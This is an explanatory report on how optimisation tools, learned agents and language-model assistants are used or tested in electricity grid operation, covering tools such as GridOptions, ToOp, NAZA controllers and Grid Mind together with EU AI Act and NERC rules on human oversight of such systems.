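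GridOptions presents the evidence for and against each option only as calculated effects. A strategy may turn most of the red cells white but leave one hour overloaded, or it may clear the overloads in every hour but require three switching operations. The tool gives no confidence score and does not estimate how a strategy would perform if the forecast were wrong.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent, which would bring a line at 110 per cent back to its limit or below. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieves congestion for several hours. They also report that the strategies are significantly better than those operators often consider, but they give no figure and leave a detailed analysis to a later article. These results are calculated from forecasts, so they do not show how often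 operators adopted a strategy, whether it worked the next day, or how much redispatch it saved.

A full search every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand a new set of unfamiliar strategies each evening. For the first deployment, TenneT therefore ran the search separately on many past days and drew up a fixed shortlist with the operators, to be revised perhaps once a month. Each evening the tool only tested this shortlist against the new forecast and displayed the results.

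Using a fixed list is similar to how operators reuse familiar actions, but the actions on the list come from a much wider search. However, the list may not include the best layout for an unusual day. Viebahn and colleagues later evaluated the tool with its eight users, but they do not say whether a daily search has replaced the list. Koster and colleagues confirm that advice still goes only from the tool to the operators.

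### Why optimisation arrived before learned agents

Artelys won its competition with a neural network trained to propose topology actions, then helped TenneT build a tool that does not use one. No published comparison explains this choice, but it is understandable given the conditions of the task.

A trained neural network's main advantage is speed, which matters little when an hour is available. With nine substations and at most three splits, a conventional program can examine every permitted layout, so it doesn't need a neural network to narrow the search. Its results are also easier to defend, because operators who ask why a strategy is on the list can see the flows calculated by a program the control room already trusts. When a new line enters service, the program needs only an updated grid model, whereas an agent may need retraining and new tests.

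None of these advantages is permanent. The number of layouts grows quickly with the area covered, and a tool for real-time use would have minutes or seconds to run instead of an hour. Viebahn and colleagues list machine learning as one way to speed up later versions, and cite enliteAI's day-ahead agent as an example. A learned program could then suggest layouts while a conventional solver still checked them.

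The tools have not arrived where operators most need them. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from an American national laboratory, identifies emergency operation as the part of the job that most needs assistance. GridOptions supports operators the evening before, which is the calmest part.

### Other topology tools

The German system operator 50Hertz and its Belgian sister company Elia are testing a related tool, ToOp, in grid operation, according to *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (2026). The paper puts the 2025 cost of redispatch in the EU at €5.4 billion, which explains the interest in cheaper remedies.

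ToOp uses MAP-Elites, a search method that imitates evolution. It keeps an archive of the best plan found so far for each type of solution, for example one that changes a single substation and another that changes two. The program makes small random changes to the archived plans, and a new plan replaces the stored one of the same type if it is better. GridOptions examines every plan and then selects a varied list, while MAP-Elites maintains variety throughout the search without having to examine them all, so it can cover much larger grids but may miss the best solution.

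Like GridOptions, ToOp relies on the DC approximation during its search. A varied archive of plans offers some protection, because if the full calculation rules out one plan, another may pass. But *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* warns that variety doesn't guarantee that one will.

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) applied this kind of search to real planning data from European grids. The method tried topology actions first and left any remaining congestion to redispatch. Each test covered a single moment of one past day, and results on the same grid varied greatly between moments. A good result for 8 a.m. is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform during the rest of the day. A plan that changed the grid layout at every step would also be hard for operators to carry out.

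NESO, Britain's system operator, compared the tools available to system operators and found that only a handful of operators were in the early stages of using machine learning for topology. It also found that the tools' user interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms and that the tools were not connected to the systems operators use to monitor and control the grid. Its project page, *Network Topology Optimisation*, proposes a worldwide group to develop a usable tool for all transmission companies. In Germany, *InnOpTEM* includes reinforcement learning among four approaches to topology, mainly for decision support, and *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a control room recommender as a future goal.

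### Language models on the control room network

Some control rooms, or at least the offices around them, now use language-model tools, mostly to find and summarise information. Fraunhofer's GridCompanion is among the most cautiously designed. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reports that it runs entirely on the grid company's own computers, with models such as Mistral Small 4, and has read-only access to existing applications. It can collect data about a fault, help evaluate a load-flow study or draft documentation, but cannot operate a switch.

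The article, dated 1 July 2026, reports first uses in "operational grid environments" to test such tasks. It names no company and gives no results. A model with read-only access cannot disconnect a line by itself, but it could leave the most important overload out of a summary, and an operator who relied on that summary could make a bad decision.

American laboratories are also testing models on local computers. The national laboratory NREL, now called NLR, described its eGridGPT report as the first research to apply language models to decisions in the grid control room. The same line of work produced an alarm dashboard that runs on a local model, which NLR presented in *Control Room of the Future* (Choi 2026).

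Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), where the ACAT experiment took place, announced work in 2026 to evaluate AI tools, not deploy them. In the spring it set up a programme to develop and test AI for grid operators, starting in a full control room simulator. AZoM, which carried the announcement, quotes an adviser who wants operators to try the tools "without real-world consequences". In July, PNNL (2026) also announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business to test systems that combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of physics, for example to help operators decide where to shut off power during wildfires.

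PNNL cites data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds, as one reason for these tools. As with cascades, automatic equipment has to respond to changes this fast, although a tool could help operators prepare for them.

*GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports on a smaller PNNL project in which a language model wrote a correct database query in all 64 test cases. The test was narrow, covering only two kinds of question, repeated for 16 regions and two types of weather event. The researchers say freer wording needs more testing.

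### Two claims of daily use

The strongest claim for a language-model tool in service comes from its vendor. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) is by an executive of OATI, the American software company that built the tool, AI Genie, with the California ISO. The ISO runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 to take out transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time.

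According to Khuhro, AI Genie is in production. Each night it analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. One agent writes the nightly report and flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the supporting evidence and make the final decision.

Forty hours for 700 requests is about three and a half minutes each, so a prepared report would plausibly help. But the eight minutes are computing time, and Khuhro does not say how many of the 40 hours remain or what share of dangerous requests the agents miss. The audience at the panel he describes asked about such misses, and the answer was to compare the output with older methods and keep people involved. The tool's job is also very different from relieving line B, because most of the review happens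 before the equipment goes out of service.

China Daily (2025) reports that a typhoon reached China's Zhejiang province at about 4.30 a.m. on 30 July 2025, and that a fault disconnected a power line a few hours later. At 8.19 a.m., according to the report, Cai Yunjie, a dispatcher at State Grid's Jiaxing company, dealt with the fault "swiftly" with help from Qihang, which the company calls a virtual chief dispatcher. The report shows that a human dispatcher was in charge. One success reported in a state-owned newspaper is not enough to tell whether Cai would have been slower without the tool, or how often its advice is wrong.

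### RTE's zone controllers

The controllers that RTE has allowed to act by themselves are called NAZA, the French abbreviation for new adaptive zone controllers. They use neither the design of the learned agents in the competitions RTE organised nor that of the assistant it proposed for operators.

RTE's automatic controllers exist because it has chosen to build fewer lines. Wind and solar farms rarely produce at full power, so a grid designed for their maximum output would be partly idle most of the time. RTE instead accepts occasional overloads, curtails the farms when these occur and compensates the owners (RTE, 2025). In *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025), the French energy regulator, CRE, cites RTE's estimate that this policy saved about €1.8 billion of investment between 2021 and 2024, at a cost of about €15 million a year in curtailed energy. The policy works only if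 an operator or a controller curtails the right farms in time.

*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, an RTE presentation (Parisot, 2025), places the controllers between two older layers. Protection equipment reacts within milliseconds, and the control room plans from days to minutes ahead. A NAZA controller works in seconds and covers about ten substations on the 63- and 90-kilovolt grid. It runs in a closed loop, measuring the flows, acting and measuring again without waiting for approval.

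It chooses its actions by model predictive control. In general, this method predicts the flows over the next few steps, finds the cheapest set of actions that keeps them within limits, carries out only the first action and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. In its simplest form, the prediction for a line is:

f(k+1) = f(k) − Σᵢ sᵢ × cᵢ(k)

Here f is the flow, cᵢ is the additional curtailment at farm i, and sᵢ is how much the flow falls for each megawatt curtailed there. Suppose a line carries 106 megawatts against a limit of 100, with s₁ = 0.6 and s₂ = 0.2. Relieving the line takes 10 megawatts of curtailment at farm 1 or 30 at farm 2, so the controller curtails farm 1 if both cost the same per megawatt. If the wind then drops, the controller can lift the curtailment at its next calculation. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation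 curtailment* (2018) describes an earlier controller of this kind that could also use batteries.

A NAZA controller acts only within its own zone and follows set-points from the control room layer above it. Curtailment is also fairly low-risk, because an unnecessary cut wastes energy and money but can be reversed, whereas a badly chosen split might overload another line. The controller uses model predictive control, which adapts to new measurements but does not learn from experience, so engineers can examine its model and limits in advance, much as they do with protection settings.

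CRE counted three of these controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. Its targets are ten more in each of 2025 and 2026, then 15 more in each of 2027 and 2028, which would bring the total to 65. Coordination becomes more important as the number grows, because many of the farms connect to local grids run by another company, Enedis, which is developing its own curtailment system. Without coordination, the controllers and Enedis's system could both respond to the same surplus and curtail far more than necessary. CRE set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for making them compatible across the country.

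### Grid Mind

Grid Mind is closer to the autonomous agents in the competitions. Developers at the Californian research arm of State Grid, China's largest grid company, built it. It is unrelated to GridMind, the language-model assistant from Argonne National Laboratory. Shi and Wang (2019) presented Grid Mind as a basis for autonomous dispatch and control.

Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a Grid Mind agent that keeps voltages within their range, using tens of thousands of scenarios on a 14-bus test grid, with promising results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) examined what the agent had learned. Each action set the voltage of every generator at once. Low voltage never occurred on this grid, even with every load at 120 per cent of normal, and three generators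 started above the upper limit. The agent had found two sets of voltages, each of which worked in every scenario. An engineer could have used either one as a fixed setting, so the number of scenarios made the test look much harder than it was.

Grid Mind's developers reported in 2020 that they had installed a later prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. It exchanged data with the control centre's software every five minutes and was retrained periodically, so unlike NAZA it does learn. Their evidence came from calculations on snapshots of the real grid, which do not show whether the prototype's settings reached the generators without an operator's approval, or what would have stopped a bad setting. Grid Mind is therefore weak evidence that a learning agent has controlled a transmission grid.

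### European rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. As adopted, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introduction says that these components protect infrastructure directly but are not needed for it to function.

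It is unclear which grid tools this covers. An agent that splits substations by itself to prevent a cascade seems to be covered. GridOptions is a less clear case because it advises operators a day ahead and they check its proposals. It may not even count as AI under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude some programs that only speed up established optimisation methods. A NAZA controller acts on the grid in seconds, but it might also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. GridCompanion certainly contains AI, but it may have no safety function because it is a read-only assistant for analysis and documentation.

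For systems that qualify, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

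Article 14 does not require a human to approve each action. It requires confirmation by two people for certain biometric identification systems, but has no equivalent rule for electricity. An agent that acts unless the operator vetoes the action could therefore comply, provided the operator has enough time to judge each action before it takes effect.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. They will generally cover a high-risk system already in service by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. System operators therefore have more than a year to introduce tools before the duties apply, although they must already follow other rules on grid security. For example, European network rules require transmission companies to train and certify the people who operate the grid in real time.

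### North American rules on who may operate

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the grid, requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold its certificate. Candidates must pass an examination and then keep up their training. An uncertified trainee may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who remains responsible for it.

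A recommender fits these rules easily, since the certified operator still decides. An autonomous agent does not qualify as a trainee under supervision, because the standard concerns people and there is no examination for software.

A different NERC standard does allow automatic action by remedial action schemes, which detect a specified condition, such as the loss of a certain line, and carry out a planned response, such as disconnecting a generator. The regional reliability coordinator must review a scheme before a company puts it into service or changes how it functions, and planners must re-evaluate it at least every five years.

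An agent with a short list of tested actions might pass such a review, but one that keeps learning would be much harder to fit into the review process, because each retraining could change how it responds to the same fault. The company might have to resubmit it each time.
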